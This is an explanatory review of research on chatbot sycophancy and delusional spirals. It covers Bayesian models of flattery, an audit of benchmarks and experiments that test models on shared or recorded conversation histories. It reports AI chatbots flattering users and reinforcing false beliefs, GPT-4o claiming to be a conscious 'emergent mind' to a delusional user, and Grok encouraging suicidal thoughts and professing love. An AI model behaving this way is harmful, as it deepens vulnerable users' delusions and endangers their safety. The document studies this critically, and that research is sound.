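An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing facts, but it can still choose which truths to mention. When the user voices a worry, a truthful flatterer can report an alarming fact if at least one of its two facts is alarming, which happens 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. When the user says that vaccines are safe, it reports an alarming fact only if both are alarming, or (2/5)² = 16% of the time. If the chatbot always flatters, the chance that the next fact is alarming is

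0.64 × b + 0.16 × (1 − b)

For an undecided user this chance is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so most users start by drifting towards the truth. But once a user's belief in the falsehood passes about 71%, the chance exceeds one half, and true facts push the user further from the truth. Three alarming facts at the start are enough to pass that point. In the simulations, truthful flatterers caused fewer spirals than flatterers that could invent facts, but the rate still rose with π.

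Another remedy is to warn users. Chandra and colleagues' user knew everything about how the chatbot works except the value of π, which the user had to estimate during the conversation. When the chatbot agreed too often, the user began to discount its replies and stayed nearly undecided. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards the rate fell, because heavy flattery is easy to notice.

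The remedies also interfere with each other. A suspicious user was more likely to spiral with a chatbot that flattered using only true statements than with one that made things up, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of flattery. A suspicious user was still less likely to spiral with the truthful chatbot than an unsuspecting user was.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested whether selective evidence misleads real people as well as ideal Bayesians. The 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence.

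Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 becomes more confident without getting closer to the rule. This tended to happen with the ordinary chatbot. Only 5.9% of its users found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. When the chatbot took its sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers, regardless of the participant's guess, 29.5% found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

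The underlying model was the same in both groups, and the main difference was whether the evidence depended on the user's guess. The result supports the mechanism in Chandra and colleagues' model. It doesn't show that the same process can produce a delusion, because the puzzle took about five minutes and nobody had a personal stake in the answer.

### Flattery as a fault of the model

Defenders of the model-level view can accept the whole Bayesian argument and argue that it supports their position. The flattery rate π is a fixed property of the chatbot, set before the conversation begins. If it is zero, catastrophic spirals almost disappear, even though the user has not changed. The loop then explains how a flaw in the model causes harm. Chandra and colleagues themselves call sycophancy the "root cause" and recommend that developers address it directly.

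But π alone does not determine how a conversation ends. When π is 1, identical users of the same chatbot become certain of opposite things, depending on which opinions they happened to voice early on. Warning the user also lowers the rate of spirals without changing π. To predict harm, a developer would need to know about both the chatbot and its users.

A later model makes this dependence explicit. In Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, a single number H stands for the user's belief. It is zero when the user is undecided, positive when they lean towards the delusion and negative when they lean towards reality. For a user with no initial leaning either way, and leaving aside outside evidence, H changes over time according to

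dH/dt = a × H − 2r × sinh(H), where a = aₑ × a_f

The first term pushes the belief further in its current direction. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user (aₑ) and how much the user responds to flattery (a_f). The second term, with strength r, is the user's own tendency to return to an undecided state. The user becomes undecided again if a is below 2r, but if a is above 2r, any small leaning grows into a firm belief, which may be true or false.

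Let r be 0.5, so that the threshold is 1, and let the chatbot's echo be 1.2. A user whose response to flattery is 0.8 has a product of 0.96 and returns to being undecided. A user whose response is 1 has a product of 1.2, and if they start with a slight leaning towards the delusion, their belief in it settles at about 74% confidence. The same chatbot is therefore harmless to the first user but misleads the second. If either factor is zero there is no spiral, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the spiral is due to the chatbot. Multiplying the factors is an assumption, though, and the researchers did not estimate either one from real conversations.

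The flattery rate may not be fixed either. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, describe Gallacher's extension of the Bayesian model, in which the chatbot becomes more or less sycophantic depending on how satisfied the user is. This feedback speeds up the spiral and allows sycophancy to develop during the conversation. A defender of the model-level view would answer that a readiness to flatter satisfied users is another disposition in the weights. That may be right, but even so a tester who measured π only on opening messages would get the wrong number.

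### Four levels of alignment

The methodological version concerns what a test result entitles anyone to conclude. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, distinguish four levels at which researchers can collect evidence of alignment:

- The model level covers the properties that training gives the weights.
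- The response level covers the quality of replies to fixed inputs, for example whether they are true. Most well-known tests work at this level.
- The interaction level covers how a model takes part in a longer exchange, such as whether it asks about an unclear request or helps the user check an answer.
- The deployment level covers a whole system in use, with its users, rules and human oversight.

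They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is again the model's weights. S, the "scaffolding" around the model, corresponds to the product settings s and includes tools and the interface. C is the context, including the users, the task and whoever oversees the system.

The main argument for this view is about identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the available data could in principle determine its value. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about medicines. The first passes each question straight to the model. The second instructs the model to ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before recommending anything. When someone asks whether two drugs interact, the first system answers at once, while the second asks for the missing information before it answers. Both systems have the same weights, so nobody can tell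 which one behaves better by measuring the model alone.

This argument is valid, but it proves less than it may seem to. As Vishwarupe and colleagues say, it fails if S and C are fixed or irrelevant. It is also weak when testers vary S and C and record them. Testing the model with each clinic's instructions can show how it behaves under them. Every test uses some scaffolding and context, even if the system prompt is empty, so the mistake is to leave them out of the report or apply the result to a different product.

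The argument also doesn't clear the model of blame, since knowing S without M would not determine B either. Someone who thinks of a model as a rule covering every possible input can agree with each step, because the second clinic's instructions are part of the input. On that view, the example exposes a gap in testing but doesn't help settle what causes the misbehaviour.

The formula also leaves out time. The user is part of C, the background against which the system operates, whereas in the theories of belief amplification the user changes with every reply. B can therefore depend on M, S and C even in a single question and answer, where there is no feedback.

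### The audit of 16 benchmarks

Vishwarupe and colleagues examined how far existing benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) take scaffolding and context into account. They covered ten influential benchmarks, one test of LLM judges as a control, and later five more benchmarks. Two outside coders scored every test from 0 to 2 on whether it measured each of eight aspects of interaction. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

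None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether a reply helps users check it, such as by pointing out what the model is unsure about. Only τ-bench received any credit, a score of 1, for measuring whether users can steer how the model reaches its answer. The four benchmarks designed around interaction covered different parts of it. For example, CURATe tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about a user, and Common Ground tests how two partners repair misunderstandings.

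WildBench takes its tasks from more than a million real conversations, but this does not make the test realistic, because it scores only a single final reply to each task.

The audit supports the complaint that researchers test interaction unevenly, but it has limited relevance to delusions. Its eight aspects include neither sycophancy nor changes in the user's beliefs, so a benchmark could get full marks and still miss a delusional spiral. The auditors also chose the benchmarks themselves and took the eight aspects largely from research on human–computer interaction. They accept that criteria from another field would have produced a different audit.

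They also discuss the objection that companies already study their deployed products through usage data and A/B tests. They reply that clicks and return visits measure whether a product serves the company's goals, which may not be the user's. The A/B tests before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 support this, since they favoured the sycophantic version.

### The test of 180 transcripts

The audit cannot show that the missing measurements would make any difference, so Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave 15 medical, legal and technical requests to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Twelve requests left out important information, and three were complete. Each model answered every request under four system prompts. One set up a plain chatbot, one told the model to clarify the request first, one told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one told it to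 help the user verify the answer.

This produced 180 transcripts. Two coders scored them from 0 to 2 without knowing which system prompt the model had received. Where they disagreed, the lower score counted. The average scores for helping the user verify the answer, on the incomplete requests, were:

| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
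| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the verification prompt, Claude got the top score in all 12 transcripts, while GPT-4o's average did not change. Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot, although the differences in its scores could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The effect of the prompt therefore depends on the model, which is a statistical interaction between model and product. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested the prompts separately for each model and did not directly test whether the models differed, but Claude's score rose too much for this to matter much.

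The finding about GPT-4o is less certain, because each average comes from only 12 transcripts. The paper also includes an illustrative GPT-4o conversation, from outside the blinded test, in which the verification prompt received the top score of 2. GPT-4o may therefore respond to such prompts on some questions, even though its average did not change in the experiment.

The results also cast doubt on two of the paper's claims. The researchers propose that evidence from one level sets an upper bound on what anyone can claim at higher levels. But Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot, which they treat as the response-level baseline, and 2.00 with a better prompt, so the baseline was not an upper bound. The researchers also conclude that the gap in verification support cannot be closed at the model level. But if the right prompt does nothing for GPT-4o, changing the model may be the only way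 to close its gap.

The experiment gives good evidence that a model's score under one system prompt may not hold under another, and that the size of the change depends on the model. Both findings concern model-level and system-level causes. The researchers did not vary how users reacted to the replies or measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, so we cannot tell from their results whether a user and a model make each other worse.

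## What an experiment must vary to tell the two apart

A third position is that the question of whether a failure comes from the model or the interaction has no answer until someone specifies what would change and what would stay the same. Suppose ChatGPT gives a hotline number early in a conversation but a harmful answer much later. The same model did better when the history was shorter, and a different model might have done better with the same long history.

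A claim that something is a property of the model holds only under fixed conditions. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) had models do tasks with software tools and deleted their earlier written reasoning from the history. Some models performed much worse, while others were unaffected. The paper calls this sensitivity a property of the model only for a fixed family of tasks, scoring method and procedure. A new version of the model or a new kind of task needs a new measurement.

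The question is still empirical, because an experiment can measure the result once someone has specified the comparison. Which comparison is useful depends on what the person asking can change. A developer can change the weights and the product but not the users, while a psychiatrist may be able to help the user but can't retrain the model.

### Four things to change

An experimenter can replace the model, replace the user, replace the history, or cut the feedback between user and model.

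To compare two models, the experimenter can give both the same conversation history and look only at their next replies, or let the same simulated user start a new conversation with each. The first method shows what the models do in one situation, while the second also includes the different situations that their own replies lead to.

Researchers can easily replace simulated users, as Aquilina and colleagues did by giving theirs the same instructions about distress with or without a delusional belief. This is harder with people, because nobody can assign delusions at random, and people who have them also differ from others in sleep, illness and much else. Researchers can still assign the model at random among people with delusions and among people without them, then check whether the gap between models is larger in one group. If it is larger among deluded users, the model matters more for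 them, but researchers still wouldn't know whether the delusion is the reason.

A replacement history can differ from the original in many ways, so experimenters often change only part of it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the user's messages and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". This also made the history much shorter, so the paper also tested a version that repeated the word until it matched the length of the original reply.

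To cut the feedback, the experimenter fixes the user's messages in advance, so they don't depend on the replies. If the messages come from a recorded conversation that spiralled, the feedback has already shaped them. Even if a replay went as badly as the original, it wouldn't show that the feedback was unnecessary, because the user might never have written those messages without it. It would be better to use messages that the same simulated user wrote to a chatbot that only acknowledged each one.

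### Two models and two kinds of user

The following figures are invented. They give the percentage of conversations in which each model reinforces a false belief.

| | Calm users | Delusional users |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 60% |
| Model B | 2% | 4% |

A tester who recruits only calm users will find no difference between the models, however many conversations they run. With delusional users, the models' failure rates differ by 56 percentage points. Similarly, a tester who uses only model B would conclude that the type of user hardly matters, because delusional users raise its failure rate by only 2 points, compared with 58 for model A.

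A main effect is the average effect of one factor over the levels of the other. If both kinds of user count equally, the main effect of the model is

(0 + 56) ÷ 2 = 28 points

and if both models count equally, the main effect of the user is

(58 + 2) ÷ 2 = 30 points

The choice of model makes no difference for calm users and twice the average difference for delusional users, so these averages describe neither group.

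The statistical interaction is the gap between the models among delusional users minus the gap among calm users:

(60 − 4) − (2 − 2) = 56 points

Starting with the users gives the same result, since 58 − 2 is also 56. Compared with model B and calm users, switching to model A adds nothing to the failure rate, and switching to delusional users adds 2 points. If the two effects added up, model A would fail with 4% of delusional users. The other 56 points of its failure rate appear only when model A is paired with delusional users.

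The size of a statistical interaction depends on the scale. If switching models doubled the failure rate from 1% to 2% among calm users and from 30% to 60% among delusional ones, the interaction would be large in percentage points but zero in ratios. Publishing the rate for every combination of model and user is therefore safest.

A statistical interaction also doesn't show that user and model influence each other over successive turns. Model A could fail with 60% of delusional users in its first replies, before they have reacted to anything. To find out, the experimenter would also have to test the model with delusional users whose messages stay the same whatever it replies. If model A still failed with 60% of them, users' reactions to its replies would have added nothing to the failure rate. If the rate fell to 20%, the other 40 points would depend on those reactions.

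### How the mix of users changes the shares

Suppose first that half of all users are delusional. Model A then fails in 31% of conversations and model B in 3%. Replacing A with B would lower the failure rate by 28 points, preventing 90% of A's failures. Keeping A but making every user calm would lower it by 29 points, preventing 94%. These shares add up to 184% because most of the failures happen only when model A talks to a delusional user, so either change prevents them.

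Now suppose that only 1% of users are delusional. The overall rates are

Model A: 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60% = 2.58%

Model B: 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 4% = 2.02%

Replacing the model now prevents 0.56 of 2.58 points, or about 22% of A's failures, and making every user calm prevents a similar share. The rest are failures with calm users, which are equally common with both models. The model's share of the failures fell from 90% to 22% because the mix of users changed, even though each model responds to every kind of user exactly as before.

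The difference can still matter despite its smaller share. In a million conversations, model A would cause 5,600 more failures than model B, all of them among the 10,000 conversations with delusional users. In a random sample of 1,000 conversations with each model, a tester would expect about 26 failures with A and 20 with B, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In 100 conversations with delusional users for each model, the tester would expect 60 failures with A and 4 with B.

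The mix of users can even reverse a comparison. Suppose model B runs in a service for people with psychosis, where half the users are delusional, and model A runs in a general product, where 1% are. Model B fails in 3% of its conversations and model A in 2.58%, so B looks worse, although it does at least as well as A with each kind of user. Von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, found this pattern in early COVID-19 figures. In March 2020, the share of confirmed cases who had died was lower in Italy than in China in every age group, but higher overall because Italy's patients were older.

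Any single figure for "the effect of the model" therefore depends on a choice of which users and situations to count and how much weight to give each. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, make the same point about single messages. If a rude message does great harm in a friendly conversation and none in a hostile one, its average effect depends on what share of the conversations are friendly.

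### Who wrote the history and who replies

An experiment can also vary the conversation history. In a second invented example, a simulated user has many long conversations with model A and many with model B, always starting from the same belief. Each model then writes the next reply to every history. The table gives the percentage of replies that reinforce the delusion.

| Model that writes the next reply | History from conversations with A | History from conversations with B |
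|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 15% |
| Model B | 10% | 3% |

When each model replies to its own conversation history, model A fails 50% of the time and model B 3%, a gap of 47 points. We can go from A to B in two steps, replacing the replying model and the history, but the share of the gap attributed to each depends on which we replace first. If we replace the model first, the rate falls from 50% to 10%, and replacing the history then brings it to 3%, which attributes 40 points to the model and 7 to the history. If we replace the history first, the rate falls from 50% to 15%, and replacing the model then brings it to 3%, which attributes 35 points to the history and 12 to the model.

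Both calculations are correct. Replacing only the model that replies to B's histories makes a difference of 12 points, and replacing only the history that B replies to makes a difference of 7. The remaining 28 points arise only when model A replies to the kind of history that model A produces. The order in which we replace the model and the history determines which of them we assign those points to. We could average the two orders and assign 26 points to the model and 21 to the history, but splitting the 28 points equally is only a convention.

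The individual cells are more useful than the split. A company that switched users from model A to model B mid-conversation would reduce the rate from 50% to 10%, but not to 3%, because B would continue from A's history. If it could keep model A but give it B's histories, the rate would fall to 15%.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, ran a real version of this crossing with AI agents that shopped, planned trips and searched the web over several sessions. One model handled the early sessions and another took over with the first one's history. To measure how far the second model moved towards the first, they used

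shift = (v_X→Y − v_Y) ÷ (v_X − v_Y)

Here v_X and v_Y are the rates at which models X and Y show a behaviour with their own histories, and v_X→Y is Y's rate after inheriting X's history. A shift of 0 means the history made no difference, and a shift of 1 means Y's rate matched X's. In the invented example, model B shifts by 7 ÷ 47, or 0.15, when it inherits A's history, while model A shifts by 35 ÷ 47, or 0.74, when it inherits B's. A's behaviour therefore depends much more on the history than B's does. The measure is unreliable when v_X and v_Y are nearly equal, so Choi and colleagues left out such cases. In their experiments, models tended to shift towards the behaviour of the model whose history they inherited.

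A borrowed history contains both the other model's replies and the user's responses to them. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving a model either another model's whole conversation or only the user's messages, with the model writing its own replies. Both versions moved the results towards those of the model that had held the original conversation. As a control, the researchers also had models reuse their own earlier conversations, to measure how many results changed through sampling alone.

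### Direct and history-mediated effects

Statisticians have studied such splits for decades under the name of causal mediation. A mediator is something that a cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Here the cause is the choice of model, the mediator is the history, and the outcome is the next reply. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines several effects, which in the invented example, with model B as the starting point, are as follows:

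- The total effect compares A throughout with B throughout. It is 50 − 3 = 47 points.
- The controlled direct effect compares A and B on one particular history that the experimenter has chosen. There is a separate value for every history.
- The natural direct effect changes the replying model but keeps the histories that B would have produced. It is 15 − 3 = 12 points.
- The natural indirect effect, or history-mediated effect, keeps B as the replying model but gives it the histories that A would have produced. It is 10 − 3 = 7 points.

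The direct and indirect effects sum to 19 points, but the total effect is 47. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the opposite change. Here the indirect effect is 7 points, and going from A to B on A's histories changes the rate by −40 points, so the total is 7 − (−40) = 47. In a linear system, where effects add up, reversing a change would only reverse the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects would sum to the total. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* discusses the missing part, here 28 points, as mediated interaction. It arises when a cause changes the mediator and also changes how the outcome responds to the mediator.

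Controlled and natural direct effects can point to different conclusions. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If the patient's aspirin intake stays at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. But if a doctor gives the patient aspirin whether or not they take the drug, the drug works, so its controlled direct effect is not zero. Similarly, a model might endorse delusions only after an intimate conversation, and users might have such conversations only because of the model's own warmth. The model would look harmless when tested on another model's businesslike conversations, but would endorse delusions when given an intimate transcript chosen by the experimenter.

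Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine. Researchers would need to know how much aspirin each untreated patient would have taken on the drug, which they can't find out without treating that patient. A chat history is text, so chatbot researchers can copy what a user wrote with model A and give it to model B as often as they like. This makes both effects on the next reply easy to measure.

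Effects on the user are harder to separate because a conversation changes the person as well as the text. Researchers could still assign the early and late models independently, so that some participants talk to A throughout, some talk to B throughout, some switch from A to B, and some switch from B to A. The four group averages would fill in the same kind of table, with the user's final belief as the outcome. The early model's effect would then include its influence on both the person and the text.

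### What each effect requires

Estimating a total effect requires the fewest assumptions. Fresh and Shin list the conditions for an experiment that assigns people to chatbots at random. Each participant must have some chance of getting either chatbot, and nobody's outcome may depend on which one the others got. The chatbots must also stay the same throughout. The comparison would be spoiled if a company updated its model halfway through, or if a chatbot learned from one participant and applied that to the next. If these conditions hold, the difference between the groups' average outcomes is the total effect.

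Randomly assigning people to chatbots doesn't randomize the conversations they have, because users also shape them. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and a troll who are both given a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist defuses the hostility and the troll escalates it. If researchers compared people who had hostile conversations with people who had polite ones, they would partly be comparing trolls with therapists. Comparing users who had long chats with users who had short ones has the same problem.

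To measure the effect of a single reply, researchers must compare different replies to the same history. Given that history, the choice of reply must be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Language models meet this condition better than human advisers do, because nothing about the user can affect the reply except through the model's input. But researchers need the whole input, including the system prompt and stored memories, which a chat log may not contain. They also need different replies to the same history, which are rare in long conversations because almost every history is unique after a few dozen messages.

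One way round this is to group histories by a summary, such as how delusional the user's messages have become. But the model may respond to details that the summary leaves out, and those details may also affect the outcome. Fresh and Shin also suggest choosing a point in the conversation and picking the next reply at random from several candidates. The result applies only to the kinds of history at which the experimenter intervened. With vulnerable people, the candidates also couldn't include replies the researchers expected to do harm.

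Ordinary trials, in which each user keeps one model throughout, can separate natural direct and indirect effects only under a further assumption. Suppose Y(x, z) is a user's outcome with model x and history z, and Z(x*) is the history the same user would have had with model x*. Pearl's condition is that Y(x, z) and Z(x*) are independent among users who share background characteristics W. People who are already close to a delusion may both steer the conversation towards it and end up worse whatever the chatbot writes, so W would have to include how close each user was at the start. W also can't include anything the choice of model affects.

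That last restriction causes trouble in long conversations. Suppose agreeable replies keep a user up at night. The lack of sleep makes the user's messages more intense, which draws out more agreeable replies, and it also directly worsens the user's delusion. Researchers who ignore sleep will attribute harm from sleep loss to the later replies. If they instead compare only users who slept equally, they will miss the harm that the earlier replies did by keeping users awake.

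Epidemiologists face the same problem with treatments that last for months. Vansteelandt, Linder and colleagues (2019), in *Mediation analysis of time‐to‐event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators*, developed a method for mediators measured at several visits. According to *Methods of analysis for survival outcomes with time-updated mediators*, the method allows for variables like sleep that change over time and that the treatment may affect. To use it, a chatbot study would have to record sleep repeatedly, and chat logs alone would not be enough.

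Researchers can also define a less ambitious effect by drawing each person's mediator value at random from a group, without working out what that person's own value would have been. *Does weight mediate the effect of smoking on coronary heart disease?* uses such random draws for people's weight. *Adult obesity and mid-life physical functioning in two British birth cohorts* notes that effects of this kind need weaker assumptions than natural effects. An experimenter who gives model B a random history from the pool of A's conversations does much the same. The result describes the two pools of histories and doesn't show what would have happened to any one user.

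Splitting the history further adds possible answers. A model affects its later replies through its own earlier replies and through what they lead the user to write. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* shows that with several mediators, the effects along separate paths don't always add up to the total. Li, Li and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by limiting their claim. They reused the recorded user messages, so their estimates leave out any effect the model's replies would have had by changing what the user wrote later.

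### Which design fits which question

The table lists the main designs. Each design's results apply only to the models, users and histories that the experimenter included.

| Design | What varies | What stays fixed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models continue the same history | Model | Product settings and history | Whether the weights change the next reply, but not where the conversation would go afterwards |
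| Models continue their own and each other's histories | Replying model and source of the history | Product settings and the user's starting point | Direct and history-mediated effects on the next reply, and how far they depend on each other |
| Edited replies in a recorded history | The model's earlier replies | Model, product settings and user messages | Whether earlier replies affect later ones, leaving out the user's reactions |
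| Live conversations with different models and kinds of user | Model and user | Product settings and opening situation | The total effect of each model on each kind of user, but not whether feedback is needed |
| Live user compared with messages fixed in advance | Whether the user reacts to the replies | Model, product settings and the user's starting point | Whether feedback changes the outcome, if it did not already shape the fixed messages |
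| Same model in different products | System prompt, memory, filters or interface | Model, and either the history or the kind of user | System-level effects |
| Random choice of one reply | A single reply | Everything before it | The effect of that reply on the rest of the conversation or on the person, for the histories at which the experimenter intervenes |
| People assigned to chatbots at random | Model, product settings or both | The mix of people, on average | The total effect on people, but not which part of the conversation caused it |

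## Giving different models the same conversation

An experimenter can give two models the same conversation by using a scripted user or a frozen-history replay. A scripted user sends the same messages whatever the model replies, and the model's own replies stay in its history. In a replay, the experimenter supplies both sides of an earlier conversation, and the model writes only the next reply.

Suppose a conversation has reached the user's third message. The model's history is then

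h₃ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, u₃)

With a scripted user, the model writes a₁ and a₂ itself. Two models will have different histories by then, so a gap between their third replies may come partly from what each wrote earlier. In a replay, both models get the same a₁ and a₂ from the recording, so a gap can come only from the weights or from sampling. In both designs, the user doesn't react to the model under test.

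### Scripted users

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that the newer models lacked its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this complaint by giving the same scripted conversations to GPT-4o, o4-mini (a model that reasons before it answers) and GPT-5-mini (the smallest model of the next generation).

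A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six in which someone treats the chatbot as a companion. Each had ten user messages, which began with a disclosure, went on to requests for advice and signs of dependence, and ended with a new problem and its resolution. Every model went through every scenario five times, which produced 2,100 replies. An LLM judge, a language model that scores replies against written criteria, rated them from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The averages for three of these were:

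| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but gave unsafe advice more often, and both differences were statistically significant.

The models differed much more at particular moments than on average. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, because it missed the danger in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's score never dropped below 7.8. But in a scenario about panic attacks, GPT-4o averaged 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini only 7.64. A tester who used only one of these scenarios could have judged either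 model safer, depending on which scenario they chose.

Because the user messages, system prompt and settings were identical, the gaps probably come from the models. But GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini differ in size as well as generation, so the effect of a new generation can't be separated from the effect of size. The results also rest on only 14 stories, however many times the models were run on them. The judge is a commercial product of Michael Keeman's own company, and the researchers had not yet checked its scores against human ratings.

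Scripted messages also don't adapt to the model's replies, which becomes a bigger problem as the conversation goes on. If a model asks whether the user is safe tonight and the next scripted message is about something else, the user seems to have ignored the question. This happens more often to a model that asks more questions, so the same script can be a harder test for one model than for another. A scripted user also keeps escalating after a good reply that would have calmed them.

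### One delusional conversation, five models

Nicholls and colleagues kept both the user's and the chatbot's messages fixed. In September 2025, a researcher posing as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, talked to ChatGPT running GPT-5.0 Instant. The team had drawn on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By turn 50, he and the chatbot were discussing odd perceptions as possible glitches. By turn 116, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee keep a log of evidence. Lee by then believed he could edit reality.

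The researchers then sent five models a new message from Lee, either on its own, after the first 50 turns or after all 116. They used 12 messages at all three depths. In one, Lee asks the chatbot to support his decision to stop taking his psychiatric medication. In another, he asks how to cut off contact with his family. Four more messages made sense only after the full conversation. Human coders rated each reply without knowing which model had written it. They gave scores from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. The risk and safety scores are the averages of these ratings.

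GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast's risk score was 1.65 with no history, and its rise was just short of statistical significance.

GPT-5.2 Instant went in the opposite direction. After 50 turns, its risk score had dropped from 0.33 to 0.04 and its safety score had risen from 1.71 to 2.71. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns and was 2.47 after 116. Its risk score was low throughout and did not change significantly. The effect of the conversation history therefore depended on the model, which is a statistical interaction. The researchers did not test for this interaction directly, but GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 moved so far apart that the missing test hardly matters.

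The replies help explain the scores. When Lee asked GPT-4o whether it was conscious, it said no without any conversation history, but after 116 turns it told him that it was an emergent mind. GPT-5.2 used the same history as evidence about Lee's health. It reminded him that he had called the chatbot the only part of reality he was still certain of, and described this as a warning sign. Claude often broke off the exchange, apologised for helping to build the delusion and urged Lee to contact someone.

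Gemini often tried to prevent harm without questioning the delusion. For instance, it advised Lee to stay on his medication, but argued that this would protect his ability to catalogue glitches. Claude occasionally did something similar after the full history. In one case, it tried to talk Lee out of recruiting followers while assuring him that his awakening was real.

The rise in GPT-4o's risk score is slightly exaggerated. Its overall average of 1.51 works out only if the figure of 2.12 includes three of the messages that the models received only after the full history, and one of those hints at suicide. But even if GPT-4o had the worst possible score, 3, on all three, its average on the 12 shared messages would still be

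(15 × 2.12 − 3 × 3) ÷ 12 = 1.9

which is far above 0.77.

The experiment's small scale is a bigger limitation. It used one history, and the statistical tests rest on 12 messages. The researchers collected a single reply for each combination of model, depth and message, so chance could have affected any reply. They repeated only two of the 200 combinations, five times each. Claude took the same position every time, while Grok encouraged Lee's suicidal thoughts in four replies and hedged in one.

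Length and content also changed together, because the conversation became more delusional as it grew. One informal check suggests that content alone can change a model's response. With no conversation history, Grok told Lee that it had no emotions and did not return his love. When the researchers rewrote Lee's message to call the chatbot Anima and mention the discoveries the two had shared, Grok said that it chose him too.

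### Real histories from 18 people

The 589 histories in *DelusionEval* come from real conversations. Moore and colleagues cut the transcripts into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages and looked for 16 chatbot behaviours. For each behaviour, software picked stretches in which the original chatbot had shown it often, and the researchers checked them by hand.

For each user message in a stretch, the tested model receives the original conversation up to that point and writes a reply. An LLM judge scores the reply, and the researchers discard it. Suppose that in its third reply, the model tells the user to see a doctor. When it writes its fourth, the history contains the original chatbot's third reply instead, so the user's next message doesn't respond to the advice. A stretch with ten user messages is therefore ten separate tests of the next reply.

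The table shows how often a selection of the models displayed three of the behaviours. Each column uses a different set of histories.

| Source of the replies | Endorses a delusion | Shows romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 51.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
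| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |

Given the same conversation histories, models endorsed delusions at rates from about 1% to 62%, which is strong evidence that the choice of model matters. But the models did not rank in the same order on all three behaviours. Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed a delusion, yet it hardly ever discouraged self-harm. Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on two of the three behaviours, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed romantic interest about three times as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer made no clear difference.

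With only 18 people, one unusual user could distort the results. The researchers therefore repeated their main comparisons (older with newer models, and smaller with larger ones) 18 times, leaving out a different person each time. The direction of every comparison stayed the same.

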